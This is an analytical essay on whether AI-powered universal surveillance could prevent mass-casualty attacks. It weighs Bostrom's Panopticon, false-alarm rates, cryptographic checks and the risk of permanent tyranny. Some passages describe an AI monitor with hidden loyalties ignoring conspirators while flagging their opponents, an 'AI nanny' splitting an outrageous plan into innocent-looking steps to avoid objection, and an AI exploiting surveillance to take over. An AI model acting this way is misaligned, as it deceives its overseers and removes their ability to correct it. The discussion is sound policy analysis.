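Preventing the misuse of a particular technology would require universal surveillance only if the risk would still be intolerable after people had used every less intrusive measure. The ingredients would have to be too common to control, the potential attackers would have to be too numerous and too ordinary to watch selectively, and there would have to be no affordable defence that could be installed quickly enough. Surveillance would also have to work, so preparations for an attack would have to be slow and distinctive enough to detect in time, and practically every country would have to take part.

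No technology known in 2026 meets all these conditions. Nuclear weapons need scarce material. Engineered viruses still require skill and supplies, and masks and clean air offer some protection against them whatever their design. Mirror bacteria might come closer if somebody made them, because they would multiply and no adequate defence is known. But only a few advanced laboratories could make the first ones, and watching those laboratories would be far easier than watching the public.

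That leaves recipes nobody has thought of, which are Bostrom's main reason for wanting general protection. The value of such protection depends on how often other measures would fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an easy and ruinous recipe appearing this century, and that targeted controls and defences would be enough for four out of five such recipes. The chance of facing one that only universal surveillance could stop is then at most 2 per cent, and lower if some recipes would defeat surveillance too.

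## Could AI do the watching with less intrusion?

Even if preventing the misuse of some future technology did require universal monitoring, software might be able to do nearly all of it. It could examine what everyone was doing, delete the record of almost all of it, and show a human only the few scenes that looked dangerous. How intrusive this would be depends on how often the software raised false alarms and on who could change what it looked for.

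### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Encrypting messages would not hide them from the authorities, because the tag would record whatever its wearer typed or read.

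In Bostrom's scenario, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors both watch the officers for abuse.

He offers this as an illustration and says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system. Some early readers still worried that the press would report it as a proposal, because it is vivid and includes a price. Nielsen calls the tags and officers "straight out of Orwell" and recalls the Stasi and the KGB, but he thinks people shouldn't dismiss the idea reflexively.

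Bostrom says the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost $140 a person per year. He does not predict that it will cost this little, and he does not say how he measures GDP. In 2019, when the paper came out, $140 for each of 7.7 billion people was about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, so his statement was true only on the second measure.

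At $140 a person, covering the 2026 world population of about 8.3 billion would cost $1.16 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates (roughly $120 trillion) and a little over half a per cent at purchasing power parity (over $200 trillion). The burden would be very uneven, because $140 is more than 14 per cent of output in a country that produces less than $1,000 a person each year. Rich countries would presumably have to pay for poor ones, since a gap anywhere could defeat the scheme.

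### What cheap AI changes

Until recently, governments did not have enough people to watch everyone. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes more than four full-time staff. In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or about one employee or informer for every 60 people. Even then, it could follow only a small minority closely.

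AI removes this limit. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that using AI to monitor all of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, or $315 per camera. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI models process data) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. He also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual total to $300 million within two years.

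On the same assumptions, a freedom tag with one camera taking a frame every ten seconds would cost more than twice Bostrom's price and miss most of what the wearer's hands do. Four cameras at one frame a second would cost $12,600 a year, or 90 times his price. If prices fell tenfold a year, the AI would be affordable in about two years, though this excludes the cost of the tags, data links, storage and officers. The rate of decline is a guess, but cost does not look like a lasting obstacle.

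Governments can also learn a lot without new cameras. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem* (March 2026) that OpenAI's contract with the department did not explicitly prohibit using such purchased data. Patel thinks refusals like Anthropic's help set a norm, but he expects downloadable models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest.

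### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

China has gone furthest. It has over 600 million surveillance cameras and increasingly uses AI to analyse the footage, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney. They describe Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and an electronic billboard showed his face, name and identity number and a message calling him untrustworthy. They also write that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of face recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, protesters and journalists, among others.

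Older video software could detect only the few objects its makers had laboriously trained it to find. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, says the methods behind language models are producing software that is much less limited. An officer may soon be able to describe almost any activity in ordinary words and have the software find it in a city's footage. Bostrom's tag would need this general ability, because nobody can say in advance what preparations for an unknown attack would look like.

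London's police use AI for a much narrower task. Their cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts, or who must obey court conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts. The police say they immediately delete the data of anyone whose face does not match.

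BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* notes that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The police say ten cases are too few to show bias. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to treating millions of people as suspects, and supports a legal challenge by Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in 2024. According to the South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents.

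In a later trial in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to the street instead of to vans. They report more than 170 arrests in six months and 10.5 per cent less crime than in the same months a year earlier, but this comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

### One flag in a thousand

Finding a known face is far easier than finding an unknown attacker. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 8 million innocent ones. Despite the low error rate, only about one flag in a thousand would be right, because there are about a million innocent people for every dangerous one.

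Further checks would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent. The table assumes that each check has the same error rates and that the authorities act only on people every check flagged.

| Number of checks | Dangerous people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,920 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7,841 | 8,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 7,762 | 8 | 99.9% |

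Three checks almost eliminate false alarms, but they also raise the number of dangerous people who escape detection from 80 to 238. And the mistakes would not be independent. Every check might flag a vaccine researcher working late with dangerous samples, because that behaviour resembles preparation for an attack. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged are like this, 800,000 will remain flagged however many times the software repeats the check, and at most one flag in a hundred will be correct.

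The calculation also counts only one test per person, whereas a tag would monitor its wearer all the time. If the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each day, there would be 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would cause one about every three years. Spending ten minutes on each would require about 170,000 officers on duty a day, which is not many for the whole world, so false alarms would not make the system unworkable. The burden would fall mainly on innocent people, since even if officers dismissed 99 per cent of the alarms from the video alone, the police would still question 80,000 people a day.

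Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of this reviewing. The system would send an anonymised clip to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. If reviewers judged independently and each had a 3 per cent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, fewer than one harmless clip in a thousand would reach the authorities, but if that chance were 10 per cent, more than half would. Reviewing 8 million clips a day would take 800 million viewings, so everyone on Earth would have to review one about every ten days.

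Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms but does not necessarily make each flag more reliable. Among the 89,000 or so people who Righetti thinks could engineer a virus, the same detector would wrongly flag only 89, few enough for detectives to investigate each one. But if dangerous people were as rare in this group as elsewhere, practically every flag would still be wrong. Flags become more reliable only if the authorities have some other reason to suspect the people they watch. In a group where one person in a hundred is dangerous, about 10 of every 11 flags would be right.

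Two London trials of face recognition had almost the same rate of false alerts but very different shares of correct ones. The Metropolitan Police had one false alert for about every 300,000 faces, and a large majority of their alerts were correct. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations and had only one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Either nobody on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed them.

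At the Metropolitan Police's error rate for facial recognition, checking all 8 billion people against a watchlist once would produce only about 27,000 false alerts. But police cannot put an attacker nobody suspects on a watchlist, so the system would have to judge behaviour, which is much more ambiguous than a face.

American schools already use AI to judge behaviour. A program called Gaggle searches pupils' school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm and other trouble. It sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. An Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025) found that school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 caused by homework. According to the AI Incident Database, the company says trained staff check for false alarms before schools see the alerts, so these mistakes apparently got past a human check. The share of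 alerts that officials didn't dismiss was still far higher than one in a thousand, probably because distressed teenagers are far more common than mass murderers.

It would also be very hard to know whether a detector of mass murderers caught 99 per cent of them. Testing that would take hundreds of real cases, and hardly any exist. Developers could use actors or simulated plots, but a good score on those would be weak evidence that the detector could catch someone with a new method.

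False alarms can also have lasting effects. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that the US Treasury's financial crimes office receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. Yet immigration officers search the collection about a million times a year. An AI could read every report, so a mistaken suspicion that nobody had time to examine could end up in someone's file and affect decisions on other matters.

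### Designs that reveal less

Some of these harms depend on what a system lets its operators see and keep. Cryptographers and physicists have designed several kinds of check that reveal the answer to one question and little else. Nielsen mentions two, one for DNA screening and one for nuclear inspection.

SecureDNA, a screening system that Carsten Baum and colleagues described in 2024, checks DNA orders without reading them. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into short pieces and scrambles them. Several servers, each holding only part of a secret key, transform the scrambled pieces so that the system can compare them with a list of dangerous sequences transformed in the same way. The process does not reveal the order to the servers or the list to the customer. A mathematical proof shows that this secrecy holds if certain calculations are too hard for anyone to do and the servers' operators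 do not collude.

The proof covers the calculation but not everything around it. Somebody still has to choose the right sequences for the list, make sure companies submit all their orders, and decide what to do about a match. The software may also contain mistakes. In 2025, Alan Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in how the parts of SecureDNA identified one another, although they did not break the encryption. The developers have since fixed the weakness.

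Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that a warhead due for dismantling is genuine, but its owner wants to keep the design secret. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in 2014 in which the owner first loads several sets of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead makes when neutrons pass through it. If the warhead being tested matches, its image exactly fills in the negative, and the inspector sees a uniform blank. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use with which warhead, so an owner who prepared a special negative for a fake would probably get caught. If a cheat had an even chance of escaping each test, the chance of escaping ten in a row would be about one in a thousand.

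In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed that the method could distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. Inspectors would still have to trust that the reference warhead was real. The method also needs an exact standard for comparison, which exists for a type of warhead but not for innocent behaviour.

An AI monitor could handle vaguer questions and then forget what it had seen, because its operator could restore it to its earlier state. A human inspector cannot forget a trade secret on request. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues proposed letting AI agents inspect information for possible buyers and forget whatever the buyers declined. A monitor could likewise examine a laboratory's records, report only "yes" or "no", and forget the rest.

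The difficult part is convincing outsiders that nobody kept a copy. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement identifying it, but people then have to trust the chip's maker and design. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from the sealed areas of current Intel and AMD chips using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. A government that ran its own monitoring centres would have physical access. Gaggle deliberately keeps copies, storing screenshots of whatever sets off an alert. According to the New West Record, reporters found that anyone with the link could open some of these screenshots without a password, including pupils' accounts of suicide attempts.

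Even an AI monitor that retains no data can reveal too much if its operator can choose the questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible people, so 33 answers can identify one person among 8 billion. The system needs a fixed list of permitted questions and a way to stop officials from secretly changing that list.

Bostrom proposes requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He calls this "structured transparency". Suppose that five bodies each hold part of a key and any three can unlock the data. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.9 per cent. But if one ruler appoints all five, corrupting the ruler may be enough. Cryptography can't keep the bodies independent, even if it guarantees that three of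 them must take part. Bostrom accepts that people might subvert a well-meant project, and that even one that worked as intended might inspire others with weaker safeguards.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin proposed a different approach, letting citizens watch the authorities too. He thought cameras would spread whatever anybody did, so everyone should be able to view their feeds, including those from inside police stations. Recordings by ordinary people have sometimes helped hold the authorities to account. After Minneapolis police attributed George Floyd's death in 2020 to a medical incident, a teenager's video helped convict an officer of murder.

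But recording officials does not reliably change how they behave. In a trial involving 2,224 police officers in Washington, David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned some to wear body cameras and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. The police department controlled the footage, so the trial did not test Brin's full proposal. Schneier objected in 2008 that equal openness does not produce equal power. An officer who learns your name can use it to arrest you, but you can do much less with the officer's name. Patel doubts that AI will correct this imbalance, because he expects it to give everyone more leverage over whatever they already control, and governments already control the police and the army.

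### Provably beneficial surveillance

In 2023 Nielsen asked whether a surveillance system could detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He called this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". He used "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible, and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He suggested pursuing such surveillance as an alternative to focusing on provably safe AI, which he thought would help only if good people built all the powerful systems.

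He sees some reasons for hope. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German, yet he is surprised by how little harm technology companies seem to have done with this kind of knowledge. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no effective competition, and no division of the work between people with different motives. Their designers mostly served the regime, so there may be much better designs that nobody has tried.

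The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can leave. A system that had to stop every attack would need the power to intervene and could not let people opt out. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does, which would make it easier to cover everyone but harder to get the competition he wants.

In 2026 Nielsen again asked whether such a system was possible and answered, "Not with current understanding." He still thinks the cryptographic ideas are promising. He wants a system's design to protect humane values, because relying on a trusted authority creates a single point of failure and invites authoritarianism. He considers the work urgent because governments are already expanding surveillance in response to crises, often with systems designed by the police and other powerful bodies.

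The existing designs check narrow facts, such as whether an order contains a listed sequence or whether two warheads match. Nobody has shown how to determine with the same precision whether a person is preparing mass destruction. Encryption could hide the footage from people, but it would not make the AI's judgement more accurate.

### An AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a single AI system that would do much more than watch. This "AI nanny" would connect to surveillance around the world, control a huge number of robots and stop people from developing technologies that threaten its work. It would be smarter than humans, roughly as humans are smarter than apes, but have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly making itself more intelligent. It would also have to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would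 oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, ever fewer people will be able to do ever more damage, and human institutions will be too slow to prevent that damage. He thinks an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligent AI that reliably respected human values, and would give people time to work out how to build such a superintelligence. He hates bosses and admits that he dislikes the idea, but he compares it to government, which he also considers unpleasant and necessary. A version in a philosophy journal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

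An AI nanny might avoid some weaknesses of the Panopticon. It would not get bored, take bribes or spy on a former partner, and Goertzel thinks it would have no reason to become greedy, since power corrupts people because of human psychology. But people would have to trust that its makers had given it the right goals, and they could not easily correct a mistake. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. As a partial solution, he proposes making the nanny open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions, though he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

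*Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building the nanny safely would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems as building the system it was meant to postpone. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control. The paper proposes using a copy of a human mind instead, which would at least resemble the people it supervised, but nobody knows how to make one.

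Readers of the forum LessWrong made more specific objections in *LINK*, a discussion started by Althaus (2011). One pointed out that people's opposition to an action depends heavily on how it is presented. A clever AI could divide an outrageous plan into harmless-looking steps, or become so trusted that nobody objected to anything. The same reader noted that the AI's goals could drift without any change to its program, because the world and the concepts it used to interpret the world would change over two centuries. The planned successor would itself be the kind of dangerous technology the nanny was supposed to prevent.

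Goertzel expected programmers to write the nanny's goals explicitly into its design. He accepted that this might be much harder if they only weakly understood how the system represented the world. Such weak understanding is more typical of today's leading models than of the designs he had in mind, because developers train these models on huge amounts of data and only partly understand how they work.

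Another reader doubted that the AI nanny would be temporary. Britain, for example, introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and Parliament still renews it each year when it expires.

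## What dangers would such control bring, and when would they outweigh those it removes?

British voters might find it much harder to abolish a system that recorded everything they said and did than to abolish income tax, because the system's operators could identify anyone who organised against it. Bostrom says "almost nothing" about dangers like this, partly because he thinks they are well known, and he warns readers not to conclude from this that the objections are weak.

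### Abuse by the people in charge

Any surveillance system will have some officials who use it for private purposes. In 2013 the US National Security Agency disclosed 12 cases from the previous ten years in which its staff had deliberately misused their access, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. Some of these cases came to light only because the culprits confessed, so others probably went undetected.

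Abuse does more harm when it serves the authorities. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to make him kill himself. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a Covid-19 tracking app against people whose banks had frozen their savings, some of whom planned to protest. They gave 1,317 of these customers a red code, which normally marked an infection risk and barred the holder from travelling. Officials could use the app to stop a protest without changing it. The city later punished five officials.

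Surveillance can also silence people nobody has threatened. Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, although reading the articles was legal. Bostrom worries that people who know they are on the record will become guarded and conventional. He adds that a democracy could also become oppressive if an intolerant majority used surveillance to impose its views on everyone else.

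Research may also suffer, including research that protects people. In 1948 the Soviet government in effect banned genetics because it conflicted with the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. A government that could silence every such warning might make natural epidemics worse even while it prevented deliberate ones.

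Governments have also killed far more people than terrorists have. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, and the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people. Some critics therefore think a state strong enough to prevent every attack would be more dangerous than the attackers. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild its own. If it did, a civil war could become a nuclear war.

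### Capture by a faction or an AI

An honest government could lose control of the system to someone else. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that automated police and soldiers could be completely loyal to one person. An elected leader could use them to stay in office illegally, which the paper calls a "self-coup". Somebody else could take control of these forces through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor or instructions an insider had planted.

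*Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to an AI-enabled coup, distinguishes an AI's open loyalty to a leader from secret loyalty, where the AI has hidden instructions to favour somebody. Secret loyalty would be especially hard to notice in a system for detecting attackers. The AI could ignore the conspirators' preparations and raise a few false alarms about their opponents, which would not look odd because nearly all the system's alarms would be false anyway.

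An AI pursuing its own goals could exploit the system in the same way. The system would give it recordings of everybody and the ability to send police. That could make an AI takeover easier, because the AI would have much less to seize for itself.

### How long could a tyranny last?

A worldwide tyranny that nobody could end would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no one, because humanity would lose most of what it might have become. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted much more than a lifetime. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes this to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before foreign armies defeated it. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer, became its leader. The Kim family still rules North Korea after more than 75 years.

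In Caplan (2008), *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that free countries put pressure on totalitarian ones by defeating them in wars and by showing people, including the rulers, that another system works better. He thinks a world government could escape these pressures because it would have no such neighbours. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy makes the same argument, and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that unhappy citizens would have nowhere to go. About three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

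Ancient Egypt is a poor example of how long a state can last without outside pressure, though a reader of Econlib (2005) offered it as one. Egypt had about thirty dynasties and split into rival kingdoms more than once. A modern regime would have better tools for preventing such breaks.

Succession is probably the hardest of these problems for a ruler who wants to hold power forever. 80,000 Hours recounts that Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and that Kazakhstan's former president Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on life extension efforts that produced a yogurt drink. A ruler might do better by putting an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue the same aims forever and error-correcting copies to keep those aims from changing. This would require more control over AI than anyone has today. Several such systems with conflicting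 aims might also fight or bargain, which would make the outcome less stable.

The published probabilities are rough guesses. For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is low partly because the organisation expects other countries to resist strongly. A surveillance scheme that all countries had joined could weaken that resistance.

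Caplan, in a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. This is close to the 0.3 per cent estimate, but that is little reassurance because neither figure comes from data and they cover different events. Caplan also wrote before present-day AI existed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives over a one in three chance that AI will begin to accelerate research explosively within ten years, and says new ways of making institutions permanent are likely to follow quickly. These could also preserve a good constitution, so this is not an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

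### Does tyranny create the attackers?

If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalises much of the apocalyptic residual, heavy control could increase the risk of attack as well as tyranny. Some people adopt a movement's contempt for life, as Spanish fascists did with their motto "Long live death!" Others suffer under a regime and come to hate humanity, like the fictional Ye Wenjie. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which gradually tightening surveillance creates more attackers, who then seem to justify more surveillance. He would oppose totalitarian movements before resorting to anything like the Panopticon, and he is hopeful about deradicalising people who hate tyranny, because their opposition suggests they still have moral beliefs to appeal to.

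Ćirković's central example is fictional, and even in the novel Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from environmentalism. Real cases are mixed. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, which fits the claim. But Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and Nielsen attributes doomsday cults to "a strange quirk of human psychology". Ćirković could reply that the sect was totalitarian, since he applies the word to ideologies as well as governments, but almost any fanatic would seem to confirm the claim under a definition that broad.

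Statistics exist only for ordinary terrorism. In 2008 Alan Krueger and David Laitin found that international terrorists come disproportionately from politically repressive countries. In 2006 Alberto Abadie found that terrorism was more common in countries with an intermediate level of freedom than in either the freest or the most authoritarian ones. If would-be mass murderers follow Abadie's pattern, the danger might be greatest while a government was tightening its control, and lower once the control was complete. The most authoritarian countries may also record less terrorism because their governments catch more plotters or hide more attacks.

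Repression probably creates some attackers, but nobody has shown that it creates most of them. Opposing totalitarianism still looks worthwhile, because it reduces the risk of permanent tyranny whether or not it reduces the number of attackers. But it would not be enough by itself if mass destruction became easy, since a few attackers would remain. Ćirković seems right to present his proposal as an addition to Bostrom's policies.

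### A break-even rule

Control lowers total existential risk only if the risk of catastrophe it removes is greater than the risk of permanent tyranny it adds. Let *C* be the chance of an existential catastrophe without the control, *r* the share of that risk the control removes, and *L* the risk of permanent tyranny it adds. If the risks are fairly small, the condition is *rC* > *L*.

In an example with invented numbers, a surveillance system removes 80 per cent of the catastrophe risk over a century and adds a 3 per cent risk of permanent tyranny.

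| Catastrophe risk without the system | Risk removed | Lock-in risk added | Total with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 3% | 7% |

The system makes humanity less safe in the first case and much safer in the second. The break-even point is a catastrophe risk of 3.75 per cent, which is 3 divided by 0.8.

*C* should be the risk that would remain after screening, better defences and other less dangerous measures. It should exclude risks that surveillance of the public would hardly affect, such as nuclear war. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics would fall just short of break-even in this example, even if surveillance could address all of that risk. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012 per cent for extinction from disease, the system would have to add less than about one chance in 10,000 of permanent tyranny to be worthwhile.

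*L* is even harder to estimate, but Caplan's 2008 chapter offers a starting point. He put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. These risks are about 0.01 and 2.8 per cent a century if spread evenly over the ten centuries. The difference happens to be close to the 3 per cent in the example.

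That difference does not measure the effect of a surveillance treaty. Countries could cooperate on surveillance without merging, so the added risk might be smaller. A single country might also be left because a tyrant had conquered the others, in which case much of the 25 per cent would come from the conquest and not from world government as such. But a treaty that gave one authority access to everybody's life might be more dangerous than a world government with weak police.

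The comparison also depends on what would happen without the system. Bostrom fears that if terrorists destroyed several cities, frightened governments might hurriedly build something worse. If a careful system prevented that tyranny, this should count in its favour. Caplan, by contrast, warns on Econlib that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian. He thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since many problems that people called intolerable were better than the attempted cure.

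Caplan's warning is a good reason to demand evidence before accepting drastic control, but not a reason to do nothing. One of his readers pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War without uniting under one government.

### What the rule leaves out

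The rule counts permanent tyranny as equal to extinction. Someone who thought it half as bad would count the 3 per cent risk as 1.5 per cent, and the system would then narrowly pass the test even if the catastrophe risk was only 2 per cent. The test would be stricter for anyone who thought tyranny worse than extinction. The rule also leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover. Preventing an attack that would kill a billion people would be an enormous benefit even if there were no danger of extinction.

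The rule also leaves out lost liberty, which would be certain, unlike the risks it includes. Eight billion people would live under observation from the first day, whether or not anyone ever attempted an attack. Lost research could mean fewer medicines and slower progress on the defences that might make surveillance unnecessary. But Bostrom expects effective surveillance to nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the need for harsh punishment, and strong global governance could prevent ordinary wars.

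Perhaps the most important omission is whether people could reverse the decision. If a system carried a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 3 per cent if it ran for 30 years while scientists developed a defence, and 9.5 per cent if it ran for a century. A temporary system could therefore pass the test even if a permanent one failed, but only if people could be confident that the government would switch it off.

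Because both *C* and *L* are so uncertain, being able to reverse the decision also has value. A government that waits can usually build the system later, provided the danger does not arrive too suddenly, but a government that builds it may never be able to dismantle it. When the estimates are close, this favours waiting and spending the money on defences that do not threaten anyone's freedom.

### Safeguards and their record

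One safeguard is a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so a law could limit the system to weapons of mass destruction. Such a limit is hard to keep when the data would help solve a murder. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use its TraceTogether app only to trace contacts of people with Covid-19. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which still went beyond the original promise.

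Expiry dates have worked somewhat better. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 permanent. One of the remaining two was due to lapse in 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, and that deadline helped opponents force an end to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress let the power lapse in 2020. An expiry date gives opponents a fixed time to demand a vote, but it is useful only while the legislature is free to refuse renewal.

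Dividing control among several bodies can expose abuse, though sometimes late. An American court overseeing foreign-intelligence surveillance found that the FBI had improperly searched one database more than 278,000 times, including for information on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court published its opinion in 2023, long after the searches. Requiring permission beforehand would prevent more abuse but could be too slow in an emergency. If five bodies had to agree and each had a 95 per cent chance of answering in time, all five would answer in time only 77 per cent of the time.

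Democratic countries could also divide data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, as MacAskill and Moorhouse want, so that no single government or company can control them all. *Here Are The Pathways* suggests auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and protecting their training process. 80,000 Hours recommends working out which dangers individual states can handle. Leaving those dangers to states would give a global authority fewer powers to abuse.

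The last safeguard is to build an emergency system but leave it off, though Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, describes how intruders exploited a similar dormant system in Greece. Vodafone's telephone exchanges there contained software for police wiretaps, although the company had not bought the tools for using it legally. In 2004 the intruders secretly activated the software and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, and nobody noticed for months.

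A dormant system would be safer if some essential parts did not exist yet, or if activating it took weeks of visible work in several countries. But Bostrom considers such a system, without endorsing it overall, because a warning might come only hours or days before a catastrophe. Making the system harder to switch on secretly would therefore make it less useful in such an emergency.

### Should people keep the final decision?

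In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect this to happen and think it would often be right. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants humanity to surrender its free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). Axios stood by its report. Amodei thinks AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguishes an AI that drives a car from one that governs society.

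On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact, so far only a proposal, would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

A worldwide monitoring system would fall between Amodei's two examples. An AI would choose which people to treat as suspects, and an officer with a few minutes for each alarm might accept its judgement. Keeping people in charge would at least leave somebody able to switch the system off, but it would not prevent tyranny, because a dictator with obedient automated police would also be a human in control of AI. An agreement on human control would have to specify which humans may give the orders and how everyone else can remove them.
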